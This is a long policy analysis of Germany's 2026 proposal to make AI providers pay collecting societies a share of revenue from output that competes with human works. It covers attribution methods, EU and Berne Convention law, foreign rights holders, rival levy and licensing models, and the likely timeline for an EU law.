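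Under their formula, imprecise estimates favour fixed fees. The recommended royalty rate is the informativeness of the estimate, normally between 0 for pure noise and 1 for a perfect measure, divided by the artist's aversion to risk. The estimate for the median artist had an informativeness of about 0.05. If her risk aversion is 2, her royalty should be only about 2.5 per cent of the revenue attributed to her, with a fixed fee making up the rest. Estimates would probably be worse for a commercial model trained on millions of songs, because each artist contributes less to it.

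*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) notes that a work can contribute to an output that does not resemble it, and that attribution scores can favour outliers. An ordinary piano ballad might therefore earn less than a strange recording that was hard for the model to learn. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method for images that needs much less computation, but it keeps only the ranking of training images and may lose how much each one influenced the output, which a payment would need. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) advises caution in using attribution estimates to allocate compensation.

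Providers could also influence the result. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) showed that a company can shift payments from authors to copyright-free material through ordinary adjustments to its model, without breaking the attribution rules. In a test on a small model, the authors' share fell by more than half under one method, while the model still imitated their styles. The model also became less accurate, which is a drawback for the company, but a company that owes money according to a score has a financial incentive to look for adjustments that lower it.

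*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging which music a user feeds into a generator instead of guessing what the model learned from. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, a Korean company that has built such a generator. When they replaced the recording meant to set an instrument's sound, the sound changed and the harmony stayed the same. That makes the logs credible evidence for remixes and similar uses. The travel agency, however, typed only a sentence, so there would be no music to log.

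The remaining options for a general payment on output are to divide it equally, in proportion to past use, or by a mixture of the two. Both methods are crude, but a songwriter can check them.

### Non-members, foreign works and works made with AI

A photographer who has never joined VG Bild-Kunst may have contributed as much to an image generator as one who has. Collecting societies could set aside money for non-members and let them claim it within a few years. Paying only those who had signed up in advance would increase members' shares and leave non-members with nothing. India's proposed payment for AI training would go to registered rights holders, according to Bot Populi. No collecting society in Germany represents programmers, so they would not even have one to join.

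Much of the fund could go to foreign rights holders. De la Durantaye notes that the large American companies train mainly on English-language data. If the societies divided the €18 million by presence in training data and 70 per cent of the works were foreign, €12.6 million would leave the EU, assuming the law entitled those rights holders to a share. The societies would send the money through partner organisations abroad, which usually deduct their own costs. Dividing it by plays in Europe would keep more of it in the EU, though a large part would still go to the rights holders of American hits.

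The payment scheme also needs a rule for works made partly with AI. Copyright still protects the melody and lyrics a songwriter writes herself if she generates the drums, but it usually doesn't protect output generated from a one-sentence prompt. A collecting society can ask its members to declare which parts they made, but it can't easily check their answers.

The payments could encourage false declarations. If the fund paid €1 for every registered song, a person could generate 500 tracks with Suno for $10 and claim €500. Paying per person removes most of that incentive, and paying by use removes it if the plays are real. Deezer's figures on fraudulent streams suggest that societies should not assume they are.

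### What happens if large catalogues leave

Owners of large or specialised catalogues would be the most likely to refuse free training and sell licences. De la Durantaye explains that developers often adapt general models to a particular task with small datasets, in which each work is harder to replace. An archive of medical drawings might therefore get a good price even if it is much smaller than a stock-photo agency's. Newspapers have a similar advantage with fresh articles, because news quickly loses its value to an AI service. Songwriters with only a few little-known songs would do better in the fund.

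Existing opt-outs fit this pattern. Peukert cites research showing that a few rights holders, such as stock-photo websites, account for most of the works that one opt-out service covers.

Under the formula, the payment depends on providers' revenue, not on which rights holders take part. Suppose the societies divide the €18 million by past use and the songwriter in Leipzig receives €60. If rights holders with 60 per cent of all use then leave, the full €18 million is divided among those with the other 40 per cent, and she receives €150.

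This would also tempt some owners of large catalogues to rejoin, because the more rights holders refused, the more each returning one would earn. A label with 20 per cent of all use would earn €3.6 million if everyone took part. If it rejoined after the others had left, it would earn €6 million, a third of the fund.

A discount for licensed works would remove this effect. If providers could cut their payment by 60 per cent, the share of works they now licensed separately, the fund would shrink to €7.2 million and the songwriter would again receive €60. The discount would spare providers from paying twice, but it would also reward them for signing a few large deals.

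The departures could also reduce revenue. If a music generator lost the large catalogues and did not license them, its songs might get worse and customers might leave. Zhang and colleagues argue that under uniform terms, artists with distinctive styles tend to leave first because they have better alternatives. Their model also predicts that losing several of these artists harms a service more than the sum of the individual losses, because the service also loses combinations of their styles. The fund would then have fewer recipients but also less money.

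A film director might have no real choice between the fund and a licence, just as a singer might have none if her label decides for her. Under special rules for films, German law generally presumes that directors and other contributors have given the producer the rights needed to exploit the film. The Urheberallianz cites these rules as the reason for its direct claim, under which the director would receive payment even if the producer chose to license the film.

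## Whether the proposal fits copyright law, and how it was received

Belgium already has the kind of direct claim German film authors want, but for streaming rather than AI. Since 2022, directors and singers who have signed over their exclusive rights to a producer have kept a right to payment from services such as Netflix, Spotify and YouTube. They cannot waive or transfer this right, and only a collecting society can claim the money. Google, Spotify, Meta, Sony and the Belgian video service Streamz soon challenged the law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Remuneration Rights for Online Streaming on Reference to the CJEU*. The Belgian Constitutional Court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows such a claim.

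### The Streamz case

The judges heard the case on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Belgian copyright regime exceeds EU law, EU court told* (Newman, 2026) reports that the European Commission told them the Belgian payments go beyond what EU law allows, undermine the EU's common copyright rules and interfere with freedom of contract. In January, however, the Urheberallianz had written that the Commission considered collective claims of this kind compatible with the internal market. The European Copyright Society's *The Validity of the Residual Right of Remuneration* defends the Belgian claim as a lawful way to ensure fair payment for authors and performers.

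On 19 November, ten days after Hubig's speech, Advocate General Szpunar accepted the claim in principle but objected to some of its details. According to the CJEU press release *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks a country may separate the right to permit a use from the right to be paid for it, but rights holders must remain able to permit the use for free. A platform like YouTube should owe nothing for content it has not licensed, because it already has a duty to block that content. The law must also prevent a service from having to pay twice for the same use, and Belgium may not apply the claim where it would prevent licences that cover several countries.

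The judges have yet to rule, and Szpunar's opinion does not bind them. If they follow him, Germany can point to an accepted example of a right to be paid for a use without a right to forbid it. His objection about licences for several countries would matter less for a single EU-wide payment than for a law adopted only in Germany. Some of his other conditions come from existing directives, which EU lawmakers could amend.

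The condition about free use is harder to apply to AI output. A musician who publishes her songs under a free licence may want nobody to pay for them. Under the German model she could decline her share, but an AI provider that owed a percentage of its revenue would still pay the same amount.

Streamz also does not settle the hardest question about the German proposal, which is whether AI providers can be required to pay rights holders for output that contains none of their work. Netflix pays the Belgian director for showing her own film, but the generated ballad in the Leipzig example contains nothing the songwriter wrote.

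### What the payment would be for

The government could present the payment as compensation for the text-and-data-mining exception, deferred until the model is in use. That would help because the payment would resemble the copying levy, which the Court of Justice has accepted many times. The 2019 directive's preamble rejects compensation for mining, but a new directive could change that.

But fair compensation depends on the harm that an exception causes, and companies would also have to pay if they never used the exception, either because they trained only on licensed songs or because they trained in Virginia.

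The alternative is a new right to payment for competing output. EU law already entitles authors to payment for some uses that involve no copying. When a gallery resells a painting, the artist receives a small percentage of the price, and authors can receive payment when libraries lend their books. To justify a new right, lawmakers could use Drexl's argument that societies need to secure the creative professions because both AI and a free society depend on human creativity.

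But the gallery sells the artist's own painting and the library lends the author's own book, while a claim on the generated ballad would go to people whose works are not in it. Even the press publishers' right, which lawmakers created to protect investment, does not go that far. Szpunar advised in the Google case that the right covers the wording of articles and gives publishers no monopoly over the news, according to the CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026).

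Defenders of a new right can answer that it would leave styles and subjects free. Nobody could use it to stop a generator from producing harbour ballads, and the provider would only have to share some of its income. This answers the fear of a monopoly well, but it does not explain why a cheap library of human-made stock music should pay nothing.

A new right also must not resemble a tax. The EU normally adopts copyright laws under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a majority vote but excludes fiscal measures. Tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments. A fixed percentage of revenue paid into a cultural fund would be easy to challenge as a tax. A claim that belongs to authors, with a tariff that their collecting societies negotiate, would be harder to challenge.

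A new right seems the better basis, because it would make explicit what Germany wants to charge for. It would need a political decision, since judges cannot easily derive it from existing law. Szpunar remarks in the introduction to his opinion in the Google case that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

### Silence as permission

Germany would keep the rule that AI providers may train on a work unless its owner objects. The rule has to pass the three-step test from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.

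Paying rights holders helps an exception meet only the third step of the Berne Convention's three-step test, which protects authors from unreasonable harm. It doesn't help with the second, which protects the normal exploitation of their works. When governments added the test to the convention in Stockholm in 1967, their report used photocopying as an example. A very large number of copies might conflict with normal exploitation, and the law could not then permit them. A smaller number, made in companies, might be acceptable if authors received equitable remuneration. If training on songs destroys the market for songs, paying a share of AI revenue would not make the exception lawful.

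Critics can argue that training may damage both the market for training licences, which GEMA and the major labels already sell, and the market for the works themselves. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that output which replaces a work affects the work's normal exploitation. According to the paper, this matters when a court applies the three-step test, although it does not make the output an infringement.

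The best reply is that an owner who wants to sell licences can object to free training and so keep her market for licences. But this assumes that AI companies respect her objection and that she has bargaining power. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's Google opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that press publishers can bargain, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. Germany makes much the same assumption when it leaves everyone who objects to training to negotiate a licence.

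Lawmakers could strengthen rights holders' bargaining position, though probably only to a limited extent. In Streamz, Szpunar would let member states supervise negotiations between press publishers and online services, and require the services to disclose the information needed to calculate a payment. But he would leave both sides free not to sign. A similar procedure for AI could get a company to negotiate without guaranteeing a regional newspaper a deal.

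The Berne Convention also forbids countries from making authors' rights depend on formalities, such as registration. Requiring an author to put a machine-readable notice on her website to keep control of her work is arguably a formality. In 2016, in *Soulier and Doke*, the Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected. The judges held that an author's silence could count as consent only if someone had actually informed her of the planned use. They also cited the ban on formalities.

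Supporters of opt-outs reply that an author has copyright without doing anything, and that her notice only stops an exception from applying. The convention itself lets newspapers reprint certain articles on current affairs unless the publisher has reserved the right, so it can't forbid every reservation requirement as a formality. Opponents can answer that governments wrote this rule into the treaty for a narrow group of articles because they thought requiring a reservation needed express permission.

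*Soulier and Doke* does not settle the matter for an EU law, because France had acted without a basis in the EU directives, and in 2019 the EU allowed opt-out licences for works no longer on sale. The convention's ban also protects only foreign authors, because each country may treat its own works as it likes. The songwriter in Leipzig therefore could not invoke it in a German court for her ballad, though a songwriter from Nashville could for a song first published in the United States.

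The German proposal might add another formality. If rights holders had to register their permission in order to receive a share, someone who permitted training but did not register would get nothing. The convention bans formalities for rights granted by a country's own laws as well as for those in the treaty. The government could reply that authors already have to contact a collecting society to receive their copying levy, and that such a requirement affects how they collect the money, not whether they have a right to it. The reply would be more convincing if late applicants could still claim their money for a few years.

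### Whether American songwriters would be paid

In 2020 the Court of Justice decided a dispute between two Irish collecting societies, PPI for record producers and RAAP for performers. When pubs and radio stations played recordings, PPI collected the payment and passed on the performers' share. It refused to pass on the share of certain performers from outside the European Economic Area, including Americans, and the producers kept the money. The refusal had some logic, because ordinary radio stations in the United States do not pay European performers for playing their records.

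The Court nevertheless ruled for RAAP (C-265/19). It held that the right to this payment is property under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Only the EU legislature may restrict that right for foreigners, and it must do so clearly. A member state may not restrict it, even in response to another country's refusal to pay.

Four years later the Court applied similar reasoning to authors in *Kwantum* (C-227/23). The Dutch chain Kwantum had sold a chair that resembled a design by the Americans Charles and Ray Eames, and the Swiss manufacturer Vitra sued. The Berne Convention allows countries to withhold copyright from furniture and other applied art if the country of origin does not grant it comparable protection. The Court held that member states may not apply this exception on their own, because EU copyright law protects works wherever they come from.

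If an EU law on AI output did not mention nationality, American songwriters and singers would have a strong claim to be paid from the fund. EU lawmakers could expressly exclude them. They would have a fair amount of freedom to exclude singers and record labels, because the main international treaty on performers and recordings requires equal treatment only for the rights it contains, and payment for AI output is not one of them.

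It would be harder to exclude foreign songwriters and novelists from the payment. The Berne Convention requires each country to give foreign authors the rights it gives its own authors, including any it creates in future. The convention expressly lets countries limit payments on resold paintings to artists whose own country offers the same, but it contains no such exception for AI output.

The EU could argue that a claim on output that copies nothing is not a right in a work, so the convention does not apply. This would keep more money in Europe. But the less the payment resembles an authors' right, the more it looks like a tax, which needs unanimous approval from member states. Excluding Americans from a fund for the people whose works made AI possible would also be odd, since so much training data is in English.

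### Training abroad and American trade policy

The German government wants AI providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law even if they trained their models elsewhere. The EU has set conditions of this kind before. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed it to charge airlines for the emissions of a whole flight to or from Europe, including the part over the Atlantic. American airlines had argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace, but the judges said it was only setting conditions for airlines that chose to use European airports.

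A provider that sells a model in Europe makes a similar choice. It could train a separate model on different terms for the rest of the world, although that would be expensive. On this view, the EU would regulate what companies sell in Europe, and American law would still govern the copying in Virginia.

The comparison with airline emissions is limited because emissions over the Atlantic also warm the climate in Europe, while a copy on an American server harms European authors mainly through the model it helps to build. If American law treats the copying as fair use, the EU would be punishing a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. Compliance would also be harder to prove. An airline can calculate its fuel consumption, but an AI provider would have to show that billions of files contained no valid objection. Requiring providers to keep records for future training would be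 easier to defend than demanding complete proof for existing models.

World Trade Organization rules allow the EU to protect copyright more strictly than they require. For services it has opened to foreign competition, the EU must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. A rule that applied equally to Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco would have a reasonable chance of passing this test. Its chances would be lower if an authority trusted companies that trained their models in Europe but investigated those that trained them in America.

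But the United States may not wait for a legal ruling. After the airline judgment, Congress passed a law in 2012 that let the government forbid American airlines from taking part in the European scheme, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The United States later threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that burden American companies.

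A percentage of revenue, paid largely by American AI providers, would resemble those taxes. Europe's best reply would be that the money goes to rights holders, including Americans. This gives the EU a practical reason to pay the songwriter from Nashville even if its lawyers find a legal way to exclude them. The reply would do little to defend the duty to prove compliance, which offers American companies nothing in return.

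### Paying twice

A provider that signed GEMA's AI licence would pay for output under the contract and, unless the law prevented this, again under the statute. Because the provider would owe both payments under the German model, Staats's argument that two payments are justified when different parties make them does not apply.

The copying levy offers little guidance on whether a provider that already has a licence should still pay. In a 2013 case brought by VG Wort, the Court of Justice held that an author's permission to copy does not cancel the levy where the law has already removed the author's right to refuse. Under the German model, rights holders who object keep that right, so a licence from them has legal effect. Charging a licensed provider as if it had no licence would probably conflict with Szpunar's condition in Streamz, at least if the Court extended that condition to AI.

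One solution is to deduct the provider's licence fees for output from its statutory payment. Suppose a music generator owes €1 million under the statutory tariff and holds licences for 60 per cent of the music covered. If those licences cost €600,000, it would still owe the fund €400,000. But a large label could demand €1 million for the same licences, and the provider would have little reason to refuse, because the deduction would reduce its statutory payment to nothing. The label would then receive the money that the fund would otherwise have paid to small songwriters.

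Reducing the payment by the licensed share avoids this. The provider would owe the fund €400,000 whatever it paid the labels. Someone would have to measure the 60 per cent, which is difficult for a general chatbot but possible for a music service whose licensors report their catalogues. A provider that licensed everything would owe nothing. That seems fair if the payment is a deferred fee for training, but less fair if it is a response to competition, since licensed songs can also train a generator that takes work from other songwriters.

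Licences and collective payments need to fit together even without a statute. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) contrasts the current trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payments. The term "basic remuneration" for creators in the title suggests a minimum payment that licences could add to. Such a minimum is easier to defend against the charge of double payment if it covers people who would otherwise receive nothing, which is roughly the group the German government says it wants to help.

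Output that reproduces a recognisable song should stay outside the payment. Szpunar's reasoning about unlicensed videos on YouTube would apply, because a provider should not have to pay a fee for something it has a duty to prevent. The songwriter would keep her ordinary infringement claim.

### Reactions since 9 November

Few named reactions to the German plan are on record. Hubig presented only an outline on 9 November, and the terms became known when dpa reported them on 27 November. Cornelißen and Schwarzkopp, who wrote about the plan within a day, quote no response from any authors' or performers' group, collecting society, record label, press publisher, technology association or AI company. Bitkom does not appear to have commented by then either. The positions these groups took earlier in the year are a poor guide to their views on the plan, because they did not yet know its terms.

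GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, and GESAC, the association of European authors' societies, welcomed the push for legislation at the ministers' meeting of 20 November as an "important signal", Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*. The article appeared four days before dpa's report, so Holzmüller was welcoming a demand for a law on copyright and AI rather than the proposal itself. His remark does not show whether GEMA would let its members give up training fees in return for a share of the output payment.

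One objection in the press is Schwarzkopp's doubt that the duty to prove compliance can still achieve much. The doubt is fair, since no authority can undo a training run from 2024. It applies less to the payment, which would cover songs that an old model generates after the law takes effect.

Cornelißen is also right that the collecting societies would profit from the payment. But somebody has to distribute the money, and the societies already have supervisors, published accounts and rules on deductions. Lawmakers who distrust them could cap their costs for this payment or put the collection out to tender.

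The government itself warned that the proposal could make AI models more expensive or scarcer. EU lawmakers could reduce that risk by keeping a modest payment and dropping or softening the duty to prove compliance, though the record labels would then lose leverage over foreign companies.

The scholar Schrepel published his criticism a week after Hubig's speech, but it concerns Szpunar's opinion on Google, not the German plan. The European Copyright Society had already warned the Court of Justice against deciding the same case hastily. It feared a "licensing economy" in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while authors still lack control and a fair share of the revenue. Payment through collecting societies could improve the distribution of revenue, because it would also reach authors who are not offered a licence. It would not give authors more control, because they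 would have to allow AI training on their works for free to receive it.

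## Other governments, rival models and the route to an EU law

Between 17 November and 3 December 2026, news outlets reported three joint appeals in which Germany and other EU governments asked the European Commission for new rules on AI and copyright. The appeals had 11, 15 and 13 signatories. All three help Germany's case for legislation, but none of the reports mentions a payment for output that competes with human works.

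### Eleven, fifteen and thirteen countries

Germany and ten other countries urged the Commission to propose legislation protecting copyright in the age of AI, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (17 November 2026). By the time the culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, the number had risen to 15. These were probably two stages of one initiative, involving mostly the same governments, because both appeals asked for a legislative proposal and Schlinger quotes the same slogan, "time for action", from the ministers' meeting.

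Schlinger names Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain among Germany's 14 partners, and Hesse adds Poland. The appeal came from culture ministers. On the German side, it was pushed forward by Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture and media, whose office is separate from Hubig's Justice Ministry. Weimer said that "creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry" and that anyone who uses creative work must pay appropriately for it. A government could agree with him and still prefer ordinary licences to a statutory payment.

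In a more specific appeal on 3 December, thirteen countries asked the Commission to consider giving creators a statutory right to payment when someone uses their works to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), written with the news agency AFP, reports that Germany initiated the appeal. Published summaries do not name the other twelve countries or the ministries behind it.

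At least two of the 15 governments that wanted legislation in November were not among the 13. They may have disliked a statutory payment or needed more than two weeks to get a new text approved at home.

### Payment for development or for output

"Use in developing AI" most naturally means training. Under the December wording, the songwriter in Leipzig would have a claim because a provider trained on her ballad, whereas under the German model providers owe money because their output competes with songs like hers. The provider of a music generator trained entirely on licensed songs would owe nothing more under a right to payment for unlicensed training, but would owe the German payment. A right tied to training also would not clearly cover a model trained in Virginia, which was Hubig's main reason for charging for output.

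The two ideas can still be combined. If the German payment is a deferred fee for training, lawmakers could base the right on the use of works to develop an AI system and calculate the amount from what the finished system earns. Germany led the December appeal less than a week after the press reported its own plan, so the government presumably sees no contradiction. It may also have chosen broader wording for the appeal to win allies.

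The 13 countries have asked the Commission to consider a right to payment, but this does not make them supporters of the German model. The summaries mention neither a test of competition nor the condition that rights holders allow free training.

Even so, governments' views have shifted somewhat in a year. In December 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council's meetings, summarised them in the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). It lists seven possible changes to EU law on AI and copyright. They include standard licensing terms, collective licences and a presumption that a provider has used protected works, but not a statutory right to payment.

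### Votes and doubts in the Council

A law needs the votes of 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The six countries named in the reports of 20 November have about 59 per cent. In May, five smaller countries, Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia, joined Germany, Austria and Spain in asking for a thorough review of EU copyright law (Council of the EU, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework*, 2026). If those five also voted for a law, the 11 countries would have just over 65 per cent of the population, and any four more states would bring the total to 15. Without France, the other ten would have only about 50 per cent.

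France was a hesitant ally in the spring. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI and Copyright* that France contributed very little to the ministers' debate on 12 May and that its culture minister was absent. France had signed by November. It has large film and music industries, but it is also home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, so the government may find it easier to support a payment that Mistral can accept.

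No government has publicly opposed the German plan by name. The states that spoke in May all supported Spain's call for clearer rules on training and more transparency, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*, and Croatia wanted a "fast and targeted" revision. But the Danish paper records that a few states, which it does not identify, wanted to be cautious about new measures on transparency and licensing. It does not explain why. About half of the states that replied also saw no need for now to change the press publishers' right, which is a bad sign for Germany's separate plan for the press.

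A culture minister's support also does not guarantee the government's vote. The culture ministries of 15 countries backed an earlier appeal led by Portugal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries*, expected their position to clash with that of the economy ministries. Copyright bills normally go through the Competitiveness Council, where economy ministers sit. They are more likely to focus on a levy's effect on software prices than on its benefits for songwriters.

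### Open Future's collective mechanism

The day after Hubig's speech, the think tank Open Future published a plan that would charge AI companies for selling access to their models instead of for the models' output. Any company that sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single European fund. This would apply regardless of where the company was based or where the training took place.

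In return, AI companies could train on anything publicly available without checking for opt-outs. Rights holders would get a claim to payment that they could not sign away and that only collecting societies could exercise. Open Future says rights holders would keep control by restricting access, because anything behind a paywall would stay outside the mechanism and they could still license it.

This means the songwriter in Leipzig could not refuse training on a ballad that anyone can hear on her website. She could put it behind a paywall, but then an advertiser looking for music would have to pay to hear it, and her lyrics would still be on the lyrics site. If she left the ballad where it was, she would get a share of the fund without having to deal with opt-outs.

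The novelist in Kassel might do worse. If her book is available only as a paperback and a paid e-book, it is not publicly available content as Open Future defines it, so the fund would apparently owe her nothing. She could sell a licence, but nobody has offered to buy one. The mechanism seems to favour people who publish on the open web over people who sell copies.

The payment under Open Future's plan would be much easier to calculate than the German one, because nobody would have to decide which output competes with human work. In the earlier hypothetical example, providers with €1 billion of EU revenue owed €20 million, because the 5 per cent rate applied only to the 40 per cent of revenue that came from competing output. Under Open Future's plan, the same rate would bring in €50 million if all the revenue came from access to models. The extra €30 million would come partly from people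 who use AI to write code or fill in spreadsheets.

The plan would exempt research. It would also exempt developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence, until somebody supplied that model commercially. The plan would not change the law on chatbots that fetch web pages, so a regional newspaper would gain nothing when a chatbot summarised one of its reports.

Parliament may be the plan's biggest obstacle. Its March resolution opposed a global licence that would let providers train in return for a flat-rate payment, which is roughly what Open Future proposes. GEMA and the record labels would also lose much of their bargaining power, because they could no longer refuse training on songs they had made publicly available. A court applying the three-step test would probably be stricter with an exception that authors could not opt out of. However, removing the opt-out would also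 remove the objection that it is a forbidden formality.

### Why Mistral asked for a levy

Open Future's plan follows Mistral's call earlier in 2026 for a European content levy. Mistral suggested a rate of 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue, which would raise €10 million to €15 million in the example above. That is less than the German model would raise, even though Mistral's levy would apply to all of the revenue.

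Mistral could benefit from the levy it has asked for, even though it would have to pay it. A provider with €100 million in revenue would pay at most €1.5 million a year, which could be good value if the levy also protected it from lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay well over $1 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Mistral's larger American competitors would also pay far more than Mistral, because the levy would be a percentage of revenue.

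While working on its plan, Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, though it takes sole responsibility for the result. That may help explain why the plan does away with opt-outs, which leave developers with less data and less legal certainty. The consultation doesn't make the plan wrong, and a levy that some AI companies are willing to pay is more likely to raise money soon than one they all fight in court.

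### Licences backed by a presumption

Parliament prefers to let the parties negotiate prices and to make it riskier for AI companies to refuse. If a provider refused a collecting society's licence, the society could sue, and the presumption of use would apply unless the provider had met its transparency duties.

Suppose that losing a lawsuit would cost a provider €1 million and a licence costs €300,000. If the society has a 10 per cent chance of proving that the provider used its members' songs, ignoring the society costs the provider €100,000 on average, so the provider will not buy the licence. If a presumption raises that chance to 60 per cent, the average cost rises to €600,000, twice the price of the licence.

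However, a presumption of use establishes only that the provider used the work. If the work was lawfully accessible and its owner had not opted out, Article 4 would probably still permit the training, so the provider could admit using the work without having to pay. Parliament's model therefore helps rights holders whose opt-outs are valid or whose works came from illegal sources. It does not address the competing ballad itself, although the songwriter might earn a licence fee for the training behind it.

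Many governments appear open to measures of this kind. MLex's *EU countries show support for ‘additional measures’ for AI copyright licensing* reports that a significant number of EU countries consider the AI Act's transparency rules insufficient and want new EU measures on licensing.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank that Meta helped to fund, opposes both a presumption of use and a duty to license every item. Biga argues that either would be a major barrier to data access, and that a country with restrictive rules gives up the chance to develop models that understand its own language and culture. Biga would instead keep the opt-out and standardise it, but accepts that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it.

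The brief also points out that copyright still applies to what a trained model generates, so the law can protect authors at that stage as well as during training. Hubig also focuses on output, but wants providers to pay even when it reproduces no existing work.

### India's mandatory licence

India has considered going further than any of the European designs in taking away the right to refuse. In December 2025, a committee set up by the commerce ministry's industry department proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and rights holders could not object. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would pay a percentage of revenue set by a government-appointed committee. One central body would collect the money for registered rights holders.

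The plan is still a proposal. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a text-and-data-mining exception with an opt-out, roughly what the EU has now.

The table compares the German model with its rivals. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes the German model as having two tracks.

| | German model | Open Future | Licences with a presumption of use | India's proposal |
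|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Output generated in the EU that competes with human works | Sale in the EU of access to a model trained on publicly available content | Use of a work that needs permission | Income from a model trained on protected works |
| Payer | Provider of the AI service | Company that sells access to the model | Provider that used the work or cannot rebut the presumption | AI developer |
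| Opt-out | Yes, but those who object lose their share | None, except by restricting access to the work | Yes, rights holders can refuse a licence | None |
| Recipients | Rights holders who allow free training | Authors and other rights holders, plus libraries, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters | Rights holders who sell a licence or win in court | Registered rights holders |
| Channel | Collecting societies | One EU fund, then collecting societies for the rights holders' part | Individual or collective licences, and the courts | One central body |

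The Commission could combine parts of these designs. Germany wants rights holders who object to be able to check that AI companies comply, and a presumption of use would give companies a strong reason to keep the records needed for those checks. Open Future's revenue base could replace the test of competition if that test proved unworkable. The opt-out is harder to compromise on, because a songwriter either can or cannot keep a publicly available song out of a model.

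### What the Commission has said about payment

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the culture ministers in May that the Commission knew creators were struggling to get fair remuneration. According to Agence Europe, she said the Commission was examining the exception for data mining and the existing rules on remuneration, and that she was "willing to consider new measures". She did not promise a statutory payment.

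In its reply to Parliament's resolution, the European Commission discusses payment mainly as something licences should provide. It comes closest to Germany's concern about competition when it promises to examine whether current law can limit the "adverse substitutive effects" of AI techniques such as fetching web pages for a chatbot's answer. But the stated aim of that promise is to preserve a varied press, and the reply contains no similar promise to musicians or illustrators.

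Satellifacts writes that Brussels has already called for AI companies to pay creators. That fits Parliament's resolution better than any commitment the Commission has made. In the Streamz case, the Commission argued that Belgium's statutory payments for streaming go beyond what EU law allows. This is weak evidence of how it would treat the German idea, because the case concerns a national claim to payment rather than one created by the EU.

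### From a proposal to the first payment

The date for a proposal seems to have slipped already. In June, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Call for Evidence on EU Copyright Rules* (2026) expected the legislative initiative in the first quarter of 2027, but the work programme that Cornelißen cites puts the copyright package in the second quarter. The Commission is due to publish an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in the first quarter. It may give the first real indication of whether officials are working on a statutory payment, though it will not be a law.

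Before proposing an EU law, the Commission would normally have to estimate its costs and benefits in an impact assessment, which an internal board then reviews. For the German model, the Commission would have to estimate how much AI output competes with human work, and there is little evidence on which to base that estimate. Licensing measures would be easier to assess, which gives officials a practical reason to prefer them.

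After that, Parliament's committees and the Council's copyright working party would each prepare a position, and negotiators would try to agree on a common text. The European elections in June 2029 would be an informal deadline. Lawmakers adopted the last copyright directive a few weeks before the 2019 elections, 31 months after the Commission proposed it. A proposal in June 2027 would give them about 22 months to reach the same point before the 2029 elections. If they didn't finish in time, the new Parliament would have to decide whether to continue with the proposal.

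The legal form also matters, because member states usually get about two years to implement a directive, while a regulation would apply without that delay. The next table compares a regulation that lawmakers adopt before the elections, and that gives companies a year's notice, with a directive that takes as long as the last one did. It assumes that providers pay their first bill early in the year after the duty begins, and that collecting societies take the full nine months they normally have to pay out.

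| Step | Fast regulation | Directive at the pace of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Adoption | April 2029 | January 2030 |
| Duty to pay begins | April 2030 | March 2032 |
| Providers pay their first bill | Early 2031 | Early 2033 |
| Latest date for paying rights holders | September 2032 | September 2034 |

If everything went well, a songwriter might be paid as early as the second half of 2031, because collecting societies can pay out before the deadline. But 2033 or 2034 seems more likely, since most EU copyright law takes the form of directives.

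Both columns also assume that everyone agrees on a tariff before the first bill. For hard drives, that agreement took ten years. Lawmakers could avoid some of this delay by writing a provisional rate into the law or by making providers pay a deposit during a dispute. Without such a rule, a dispute that long would leave songwriters waiting until about 2040 to be paid for songs generated in 2030.
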